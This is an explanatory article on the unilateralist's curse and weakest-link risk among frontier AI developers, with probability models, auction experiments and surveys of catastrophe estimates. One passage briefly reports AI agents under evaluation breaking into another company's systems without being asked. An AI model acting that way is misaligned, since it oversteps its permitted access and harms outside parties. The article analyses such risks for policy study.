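# The unilateralist's curse and weakest-link risk among many AI developers

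## How many developers can take the same risky step

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for harmful steps to be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning agents can act on its own judgment. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) developed the idea in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, with examples from geoengineering, biology and nuclear physics. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to the few companies that build the most capable AI models. If each of those companies can take the same dangerous step, the most optimistic or least careful of them may decide for everyone whether the risk is taken. The number of companies then affects safety, regardless of how good any one of them is.

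In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, geoengineering has advanced so far that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation considers separately whether to do so. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree.

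The twentieth nation need not be selfish or reckless. It may want exactly what the others want but read the evidence differently. The cooling also may not have been a mistake. The other nations' nineteen refusals are some evidence that it was, but they had no effect on the outcome.

Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can take or block a step regardless of what the others think. The definition includes blocking because the same problem arises in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council vetoes a resolution that the other four support. In one of the paper's real cases, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two from England, and the growing population destroyed large areas of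 farmland.

### The decisions a developer takes alone

A frontier developer is an organization that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It can make at least four kinds of decision without a rival's consent. It can start a training run, the long computation that sets a model's parameters, or weights. It can use the finished model internally, often for its own research. It can release the model, usually as a paid service that runs on servers it controls. It can also publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run and alter.

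Companies use this freedom differently. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in one week of November 2026, OpenAI restricted a security model to approved customers after the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, while the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a cheaper model. Anthropic sold one underlying model under two names that month. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, available only to verified organizations. A company can also change its mind. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* recounts that Alibaba announced in August that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top line of models, but kept the successor closed three months later.

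Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that two outside organizations tested Fable 5.2 before its release: the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic still chose when to release it and to whom. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) goes further, describing a race among a handful of companies in which the only constraints are financial and physical. That is too strong for Chinese companies, since American export controls limit the chips they can get. But those controls affect who can build a frontier model, not what an American company does with one it already has.

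Developers also face these decisions often. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counted 44 major models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, or about one a week, including twelve in the last six weeks. Many were small, cheap models that probably carried little danger. Still, Bostrom and colleagues point out that the surplus of mistaken steps builds up when unilateralist situations repeat.

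### Why the harm can fall on everyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, considers a developer that deploys artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people at most cognitive work) with goals its makers did not intend. All the players bear the resulting catastrophe, including the winner of the race, whereas an ordinary product failure mainly hurts the seller and its customers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) uses an economics term for such a risk, non-excludable, meaning that no one escapes it by staying out of the race or being careful.

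How the harm would spread depends on the decision. A training run can produce a system whose goals nobody chose, and its makers may not notice, because very different goals can produce the same good behavior during training. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes this point and also cites a case in which a model's use inside a company harmed outsiders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no customer had asked them to.

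Releasing a model lets more people use its capabilities, and a model that finds browser flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Publishing the weights is the hardest step to reverse, because a company can switch off a service but cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is stronger when a step is irreversible and weaker, though still present, when others can undo it.

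Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihood of the worst of these outcomes remains controversial. The argument about numbers applies even if these outcomes are unlikely, as long as the harm would be widely shared and a single developer could cause it.

### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Four companies were at the frontier in late November 2026: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between.

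Which of the four is ahead depends on the yardstick. On Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows Google's Gemini 4 models in the first three places and Meta's Muse Wonder fourth; these votes record preference more than ability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined measure, the top two are Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

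Leads have also become short. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, finds that GPT-4 held first place for roughly a year after March 2023 and that no later model has led for a third as long. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026. So when one of these companies develops a capability, the others can probably match it within months.

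The Chinese developers Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi are behind them. Many of their models are open-weight, and Tom's Hardware gives estimates of their lag ranging from three to nine months. The gap varies by task. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max entered Arena's ranking for front-end web development in ninth place, while no Chinese model made the top twenty in the general ranking.

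How many developers can take a given risky step therefore depends on what the step requires. If it requires the best model of the day, about four can take it. If a model as good as the best of nine months ago is enough, at least ten can, and that number grows as knowledge spreads. *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists copying, theft and independent rediscovery as ways for capabilities to reach new developers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. This much larger figure counts programs by their goal, and few of them could have paid for a frontier training run.

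The present arrangement is a form of pluralism, in which several developers continue to work independently, with or without common rules. The alternative is a consolidated project, in which one national or international organization takes over the most advanced AI development from them. Proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI research, modeled on the 1946 plans for atomic energy, are proposals for a consolidated project.

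### Four reasons why the number might matter

Why would four developers, or ten, be more dangerous than one? There are at least four possible answers.

- The most favorable estimate decides. Developers with the same aims judge the danger of a step differently, and the one with the rosiest estimate goes ahead; the more independent judges there are, the likelier it is that one of them is badly wrong. This is the unilateralist's curse proper.
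- The weakest safeguards decide. Developers can agree about the danger and still protect against it unequally, so that a thief or a would-be attacker turns to the model with the poorest protection. This is weakest-link risk: the least careful participant sets its level, and extra care by the others does little.
- Each developer adds another chance of an accident. Even if all of them judge soundly and take equal care, every additional program is one more place where something can go wrong.
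- Rivalry makes everyone less careful. A developer that fears falling behind may shorten its testing, although it would prefer that everyone slow down.

The model in the 2016 paper isolates the first of these by making three assumptions. All the agents act for the common good, which rules out rivalry. The step has the same value whoever takes it, which rules out differences in safeguards. Once one agent has taken the step, it makes no further difference if others do too. Real AI developers probably violate all three assumptions, but the model is still useful because it shows that a group can go wrong even when every member is public-spirited and equally competent.

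Rivalry is the reason people inside the companies discuss most openly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. These public statements don't measure how far anyone has reduced their precautions. But they are hard to explain as a case of one optimist overriding cautious peers, since people at both companies voice much the same worry and both companies keep going.

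### How the idea reached the AI debate

The curse began as a topic in the theory of group judgment. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, wrote a note in 2012 on how identical agents should behave when they face it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg submitted their article to *Social Epistemology* in November 2014, and it appeared online in January 2016. They took their model from auction theory, where the "winner's curse" means that the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. Their remedy, the principle of conformity, is that agents in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. Their examples include the hydrogen bomb, gene drives (a technique for spreading altered genes through a wild population) and journalists who hold sensitive documents, but not AI.

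Armstrong and Bostrom also worked with Carl Shulman on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models AI development as a race. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the danger that competition leads programmers to loosen restraints. The points about estimates and rivalry therefore came from overlapping groups of researchers, but in separate papers with separate models. Later writers on AI often use them together.

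In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues combine three kinds of actor in their account of the unilateralist's curse. They begin with the original idea that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. They then say that AI development may be subject to the curse, "with the least cautious actor determining the outcome". Their discussion goes on to include an actor who has malevolent intent, or who fails to align a superintelligent system through lack of caution. The warning is reasonable, but the 2016 model of the curse covers only the responsible developer who underestimates the danger.

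The distinction matters most when choosing remedies. A pooled decision, in which developers vote or average their estimates and all accept the result, would stop a lone optimist. It would do nothing about a company with poor security, which may well have voted with the cautious majority. Common security standards would help with that company, but the optimist could still release a well-secured model that should never have been built. Neither measure removes the pressure to hurry, which calls for an agreement that rivals can verify. Much of the appeal of merging the developers into one project is that it would address the lone optimist, the company with poor security and the race between the merged companies all at once. But it would reduce the number of accidents only if the single project ran fewer dangerous systems, or ran them more safely, than the separate companies had.

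## Why more independent judges make a harmful step more likely

Bostrom and colleagues derive the unilateralist's curse from a simple model with a single formula.

N agents each consider the same step. Its true value for the common good, V*, is positive if the step would do good on balance and negative if it would do harm. The agents don't know V*, so each forms an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error, and takes the step if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The step happens if at least one agent takes it.

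Suppose the step is harmful, so that V* is negative. An agent will take it only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error larger than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. Each agent then holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the probability P that at least one goes ahead is the remainder:

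P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Each extra agent multiplies the chance that every agent holds back by another fraction, so P, the chance that at least one takes the step, rises with the number of agents, N. The working paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) proves that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless the harm exceeds the largest possible error. In that case, nobody ever misjudges the step badly enough to take it, however many agents there are.

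### How fast the risk grows

The table gives P for errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error, so a true value of −1 means a harm about as large as an agent's typical error in judging it.

| Agents able to act | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
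| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |

When the step's true value is −1, a lone agent takes it about one time in six, while at least one agent in a group of ten takes it about four times in five, even though none of the ten is a worse judge than the lone agent. The probability is slightly below 50% with four agents and passes 50% with five, although Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% with four.

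For a given number of agents, the chance that someone takes a harmful step depends only on the ratio of the harm to the typical error. If five agents face a step worth −2, there is a 10.9% chance that at least one goes ahead. If their errors were twice as large and the harm stayed the same, that chance would rise to 57.8%. The curse is therefore strongest when agents disagree a lot relative to how bad the step is.

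The working paper also gives the expected result, which is V* multiplied by P. For five agents, the expected loss is 0.42 when the true value is −0.5, 0.58 when it is −1 and 0.22 when it is −2. Slightly harmful steps happen nearly every time but do little damage, and agents rarely mistake a very harmful step for a good one. The expected loss is greatest when the harm is about the size of a typical error in judgment. A lone agent's expected loss never exceeds 0.17.

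That reassuring result for very harmful steps depends on assuming that errors in judgment follow a bell curve, which makes huge errors extremely rare. Under that assumption, at least one of five agents takes a step worth −3 only 0.7% of the time. With a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation but makes extreme errors more common, the figure is 3.5%. For a catastrophe, this difference could matter more than anything else in the table, and nobody knows which curve fits human judgments about advanced AI.

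Extra agents also make it less likely that a good step is missed. If a step has a true value of +1, a lone agent wrongly refuses it 15.9% of the time, but five agents all refuse it only about once in ten thousand cases. Whether extra agents help overall therefore depends on how many of the steps on offer are bad and how bad they are.

### The winner's curse

In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) traces the auction version of the problem to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who tried in 1971 to explain why drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico had earned their buyers so little. The oil under a given tract is worth about the same to any company, but nobody knows how much there is. The engineers found that the highest serious bid for a tract was commonly five to ten times the lowest. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest of many estimates is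 usually too high, even if the estimates are right on average.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions in which business students at Boston University bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students underestimated the value, guessing $5.13 on average, but the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than a jar was worth.

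Larger groups of bidders also did worse in experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin. Groups of three to five made money, though less than theory predicts for perfectly rational bidders. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, while rational bidders would have made $4.68. The subjects bid more aggressively against more rivals, when they should have bid more cautiously.

Experience gives bidders limited protection against the winner's curse. Kagel and Levin report in *Winner's Curse* that people who had learned to avoid it in auctions with four bidders fell into it again in auctions with seven. Industry executives did as badly as students. Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Thaler describes two studies of much the same Gulf leases. One found an average loss of about $192,000 per lease. The other used different assumptions about oil prices and interest rates and found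 that the companies would have made a profit, but even that study concluded that 12 of 18 bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

An oil company that overbids loses its own money, so it has a reason to learn, and it may go out of business if it doesn't. The loss from a unilateral step instead falls on the whole group, and if the step is irreversible, there may be no chance to apply the lesson. Bidders also have to outbid one another to get anything, whereas the agents in the 2016 model gain nothing by acting first and would be content to let someone else act, which makes the 2016 result more surprising.

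The curse doesn't require selfishness. Bostrom and colleagues note that selfish agents could also go wrong in another way, by taking a step that is good for them and bad for everyone else. The curse also doesn't require individuals to lean toward action. If they do, even a lone agent will often make the mistake, which they treat as a separate problem. If individuals lean toward caution, as the students with the jars did, adding agents still raises the chance of a harmful step, but the curse may help by offsetting the group's excessive reluctance.

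"The Unilateralist's Curse" also compares its result with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century argument for trusting groups. The average of many independent estimates tends to move closer to the truth as the group grows, which is why votes and averages are promising remedies. But when one agent is enough to take the step, the highest estimate decides the outcome, and it tends to move further from the truth as the group grows. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of two estimates is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the highest of five by 1.16 and the highest of ten by 1.54.

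### How well the model fits AI developers

The model gives every agent the same power to take the step, but the number of AI developers able to act ranges from about four to ten or more, depending on the step. Those developers are also self-selected. In discussing who should vote on a risky step, Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to take it only because they long ago judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. Similarly, people who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build mostly did not found companies to build it. If those who did are too optimistic by half a standard deviation, a step with a true value of −1 looks to them, on average, like one worth −0.5, and the chance that at least one of four takes it rises from 49.9% to 77.1%. Merging the developers into a single project would remove only part of that increase, because the same people would bring their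 optimism with them.

In the model, all agents are also equally accurate. If one of five agents instead has errors twice the usual size, the chance of a harmful step at a true value of −1 rises from 57.8% to 65.4%. Bad judges have more influence when anyone can act, because it is the extreme estimates that lead to action.

The assumption that a step has the same value whoever takes it fits AI development badly. A poorly guarded model is riskier than a well-guarded one with the same abilities, and a second release usually adds less danger than the first. Developers also think it matters who acts. In Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes his company as a "most responsible player". A developer that believes this about itself can sincerely judge a step harmful in general but beneficial if it takes the step itself. Several developers may believe this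 at once, and most of them would have to be wrong.

The model assumes that agents care about the common good, so an agent who thinks a step harmful always refuses it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how this assumption can fail in a race. Its two developers compete for a prize that goes almost entirely to whoever deploys first. Because a catastrophe would harm both, each developer counts that harm whether it deploys or waits, and the harm cancels out of the comparison. Developers then deploy even when the expected value, including the risk, is negative. This result depends on second place being worth almost nothing, which is doubtful for most products now on sale.

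Some evidence suggests that rivalry changes what real companies do. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds at which their models would call for caution, then moved those thresholds as competition grew. A company may do this without believing that the danger is smaller. In that case, the formula understates the risk, because it counts only the harmful steps that somebody mistakes for good ones.

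### When developers make the same mistakes

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the agents' errors are independent. Developers are likely to make the same mistakes because they share data, methods or incentives. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note to the working paper that real agents probably have overlapping information, and that allowing for this would require a far more complex model.

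A simple version of such a model splits each agent's error into a part shared by all agents and a part unique to that agent. If the two parts have equal variance, any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5. At a true value of −1, at least one of five such agents takes the harmful step about 41% of the time, roughly the same as for three independent agents. With independent errors, the probability for five agents is 57.8%. For ten agents, it is 54% with correlated errors and 82.2% with independent ones. At a correlation of 1, all agents reach the same estimate, so the probability is 15.9%, the same as for a lone agent, however many agents there are.

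Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they don't make any agent's judgment more accurate. When five agents' errors are fully correlated, all five wrongly think the step is safe in 15.9% of cases, and there is no cautious majority to raise the alarm. If their errors were independent, all five would make that mistake in only about one in ten thousand cases. Merging the five into one project would not reduce the errors they already share.

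Researchers move between AI companies and read the same papers, which gives them similar blind spots. Outside testing can have the same effect: if several companies rely on one evaluator, a flaw it misses goes unnoticed at all of them. Companies may also use AI models to help assess safety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one set of test questions. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. The 60% is a rate of agreement on test questions, so it can't be used as the correlation in the calculation above, but it does suggest that a second opinion from a rival's model is worth less than it seems.

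### How far estimates of catastrophe differ

Developers rarely publish an estimate of the net value of a particular training run or release. The closest evidence is people's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, often called p(doom). The largest source is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One of its questions was about the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that between 38% and 51.4% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

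Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed its question. A slanted question would push most answers in the same direction, so it would distort the level of concern more than the disagreement that drives the curse. Results also depend on who answers. Before a public event on the same subject at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%. They had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and the researchers who surveyed them warn that this probably explains part of the gap. People who choose to work at AI companies could tend toward the opposite view.

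Well-known individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Neither man runs one of the four frontier developers, though, and the published range among heads of AI companies is much narrower. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives 10% to 25% for Amodei and about 20% for Elon Musk of xAI. Two people are a very small sample, and leaders who have given no number may hold more extreme views.

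Some of this disagreement is about what the question means. Scribner points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates also cover different periods. AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10% to 20% for the next thirty years, while Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger gives more than 10% for the next ten, as International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses. Amodei told CNN that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like a "roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments do.

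Better-defined questions may produce more agreement. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median probability of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Members of each group may still have disagreed widely, since medians don't show the spread of answers.

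Company leaders also share much of their outlook. In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed, The Business Times reports. This agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are independent judges who see the danger very differently. It doesn't show that they are right, though, and they may be echoing one another.

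Otherwise similar developers need to differ by only a few percentage points in their risk estimates for the curse to matter. Suppose that a step's benefits justify at most a 10% chance of catastrophe and that the true chance is 15%. If developers' estimates have a standard deviation of five percentage points (V* = −1 in the table), at least one of four independent developers would go ahead about half the time. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points (V* = −2), that figure drops to 8.8%.

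The published estimates don't show which case is closer to reality, because they cover all of AI over years or decades, and a single release accounts for only a small part of that risk. They also don't reliably predict what developers will do. Amodei and Musk give odds of catastrophe that would stop most engineering projects, but both keep building AI. They may think the benefits justify the risk, or that the danger would be greater if they left the field to others.

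The curse probably matters less for the race as a whole than for narrower decisions on which companies visibly disagree, such as whether to publish a model's weights. Even there, companies' different choices are weak evidence that their judgments differ. OpenAI and Baidu made opposite choices in the same week of November, but they were deciding about different models and had different commercial aims.

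## How much extra caution each separate developer would need

A developer could correct for the curse without talking to its rivals. Bidders in an auction make the equivalent correction, called bid shading, when they offer less than they think the prize is worth because they will win mainly when they have overestimated it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent in a unilateralist situation should likewise ask what a risky step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group.

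An agent's choice affects the outcome only if everyone else holds back, because otherwise someone else takes the step anyway. The others hold back because their estimates are lower, and the agent should decide as if it already knew this.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a simple case in which each agent sees only a favorable or an unfavorable signal. Suppose four developers each run a safety test that gives the right answer 75% of the time, and the step is as likely to be good as bad before anyone tests it. A developer with a favorable result can be 75% confident that the step is good. But if the other three are holding back because their results were unfavorable, the favorable result cancels only one of theirs. The remaining two leave a 10% chance that the step is good, so the developer should hold back too.

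If all four developers reason this way, nobody acts even when all four tests are favorable, and developers can no longer infer anything about a rival's test from its inaction. A developer that realizes this is back to 75% confidence and should go ahead. The solution is for each developer to act on a favorable result only some of the time, which is 53% of the time with four developers and about 15% in the essay's example with fifteen agents. A company is unlikely to decide a release at random, but if its estimates can be higher or lower rather than just favorable or unfavorable, it can require a higher estimate before it acts.

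### Setting the threshold

How much higher? Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for agents who start with the same prior, meaning their beliefs before they see any evidence. The prior is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad steps are equally likely. The agents' errors also have a standard deviation of 1. Each agent acts if its estimate is above a threshold T, and the best T is the one that maximizes

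∫ V · p(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here p(V) is the prior probability density of a step with value V. The bracketed term is the earlier formula for the chance that at least one of N agents acts, with the threshold for acting changed from zero to T. The best value of T is 0 for one agent, 0.54 for two and about 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five agents and 1.5 for ten.

A lone agent with an estimate of 1 should lower its best guess to 0.5, halfway between the estimate and the prior average, because the prior makes values near zero more likely. If it then learns that three other agents' estimates are all below 1, its best guess should fall to zero. It should then expect the step to be worth no more than doing nothing, which is why the threshold for four agents is 1.

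Consider again the developers who would accept at most a 10% chance of catastrophe and whose estimates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, now deciding whether to release a model. Suppose that the true risks of the releases they consider also vary around 10% by about five points. A lone developer should release a model if it estimates the risk at below 10%. If two developers could release such a model, each should require an estimate below 7.3%. With four developers, the threshold falls to 5%. A lone developer would approve half of the releases it considered. Each of four would approve 24%, turning down about half of those it would have approved on its own.

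### What a developer would have to know

These numbers depend on facts a developer may not know. A company that doesn't know whether it is one of four or one of ten able to take a step can't tell whether its limit should be 5% or 2.5%. It must also know how noisy the estimates are, because doubling the size of the errors raises the threshold for four agents from 1 to about 1.9. Correlated errors reduce the correction, because the other developers' refusals add less information. If the errors are fully correlated, no correction is needed.

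Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually do such a calculation. A company could still make a cruder correction by estimating how many rivals could take the same step and then lowering the risk it will accept.

The threshold also assumes that nobody will check the step later. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, since many later stages of development exist to catch such dangers. In AI, a model that a company is still testing may face further checks, but published weights can't be recalled if a later check finds a danger.

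Armstrong thinks the correction matters most where society has no such protection, as with rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. In 2016 he expected future AI to fall into all three categories. Rare disasters leave little data, so people judge them using theoretical models and reach very different views. He also advises large technology companies to consider the curse before releasing an innovation to many people at once. He thinks they shouldn't rely on their first judgment of the innovation, though they needn't abandon it.

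### When four developers comply and one does not

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that a developer would have no reason to drop the agreed threshold if all the developers are alike. His agents want the same outcomes, are equally likely to see any piece of evidence and cannot communicate, so they all use the same strategy. If that strategy is the best they could share, it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can improve the result by changing its own behavior alone.

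Real developers differ, and one may simply act on its own estimate. The table gives the chance that at least one of five developers takes a step when those that comply use the threshold of 1.13.

| True value of the step | None complies | Four comply, one does not | All five comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10.9% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| −1 | 57.8% | 21.3% | 8.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.2% | 44.0% | 23.2% |
| +1 | 99.99% | 98.5% | 94.9% |

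If all five developers comply, each of the harmful steps is less likely to happen than it would be with a single developer acting on its own estimate. For the step worth −1, the probability is 8.0% with the five and 15.9% with the single developer. If one of the five doesn't comply, the probability rises from 8.0% to 21.3%.

The other four can't make up for the holdout. Even if they never acted, it would still have a 15.9% chance of taking the step worth −1. But they do have reason to raise their own thresholds further, because a refusal from a developer that acts on any estimate above zero is stronger evidence against the step than a refusal from one that waits for 1.13.

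Extra caution also makes developers miss more good steps. When all five comply, they miss a step worth +1 about 5% of the time, whereas five uncorrected developers almost never miss it. Averaged over all the good and bad steps in the example, the expected gain is 0.33 if all five comply, 0.31 if four do and 0.21 if none does, compared with 0.28 for a lone developer. So several developers who correct for the curse can do better than one, because they have more chances to recognize a good step. These averages assume bell curves and treat a missed benefit as equal to a harm of the same size, which few people would accept if the harm were an irreversible catastrophe.

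Armstrong's proof doesn't cover a developer that profits from acting. Even a developer worried about catastrophe may lower its threshold for acting when it should raise it. In the race modeled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer that believes it is safer than its rival becomes more willing to deploy first as it comes to see catastrophe as worse, because it wants to keep the rival from deploying first. Such a developer has a sincere reason not to adopt a stricter threshold.

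### Whether people make the correction unaided

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence, from eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played games for money. In each experiment, people shared a goal but had different information, and any one of them could impose an event on the group. They usually did so too often, acting when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative even though others might know more.

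People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and some declined to impose an event that looked desirable. This reduced the excess when only a few people could impose and they knew the stakes were high. A handful of frontier developers considering a dangerous release are in a similar position, so the curse may be weaker among them than the general result implies. But reluctance to take the blame is a poor substitute for the correction, because it depends on how exposed to blame a person feels rather than on what they can infer from the others' refusals.

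In one of the games, a prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member chooses B. Each player gets a private hint that is between 51% and 100% reliable and sets in advance how reliable a hint must be before they will act on it. The best threshold is about 74% for a group of three and 96% for a group of forty. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a simulation built for a course, approximates the players' behavior with an average threshold of about 76% for three players and 77% for forty when the prize is one cent. These figures are Baldava's own fit, and Lewis and colleagues did not report them. If they are roughly right, players were about cautious enough in small groups but hardly adjusted to group size.

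Auction experiments show the same failure. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports on the coin-jar auctions, in which 419 students were told how many bidders they faced, from 4 to 26. The average bid fell by about one cent for each additional bidder, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. To keep the average winning bid from rising, students would have needed to cut their bids by an estimated 18 cents per additional bidder.

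One explanation for overbidding is that people forget to think about what their rivals know. Charness and Levin (2009) tested this in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* by removing the rivals. Participants saw 100 cards worth 0 to 99 points, which a computer then turned face down and shuffled. They made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received one and a half times that value. A bid of 40 wins only cards worth 40 or less. Those cards are worth 20 points on average, so the bidder receives an average of 30 and loses about 10. The best bid is zero, but average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across versions of the experiment.

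Charness and Levin conclude that people have trouble reasoning about what a future event would reveal, whether or not they face rivals. More detailed instructions and examples helped, raising the share of zero bids from 8% to 26% among participants who started with the 100-card task. When the researchers presented a simpler version, with only two possible card values, as a choice among lotteries, about 80% of people chose correctly. This suggests that when deciding whether to release a model, a company's managers could ask its safety team how risky the model would seem if three competent rivals had examined it and refused to release it, instead of asking how risky it seems.

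Experience may also help. Charness and Levin cite research by Glenn Harrison and John List, who found that experienced bidders mostly avoided the winner's curse in familiar roles but often fell into it in unfamiliar ones. Deciding whether to release a model with new dangerous abilities is probably closer to an unfamiliar role. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* is more optimistic about companies and cites a 2003 study by Kenneth Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. Field evidence is hard to interpret either way. Kagel points out that the data are unreliable and that overbidding often has other possible explanations.

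### Why knowing each other's estimates may not end disagreement

A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann seems to imply that developers who could talk to each other could do better than by just raising their thresholds. If rational agents start with the same prior and update it correctly on their evidence, and their resulting estimates are common knowledge, then those estimates must be identical. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the estimates, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end.

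Suppose one developer puts the chance of catastrophe from a release at 4% and another puts it at 15%. If each trusts the other to have reasoned correctly from the same starting point, they can only differ because they have seen different evidence. The first should therefore raise its estimate and the second should lower its own. Each learns a little more about the other's evidence from each revision, and they keep revising until their estimates match. No developer would then be more optimistic than the rest, so the curse would disappear, though the shared estimate could still be wrong.

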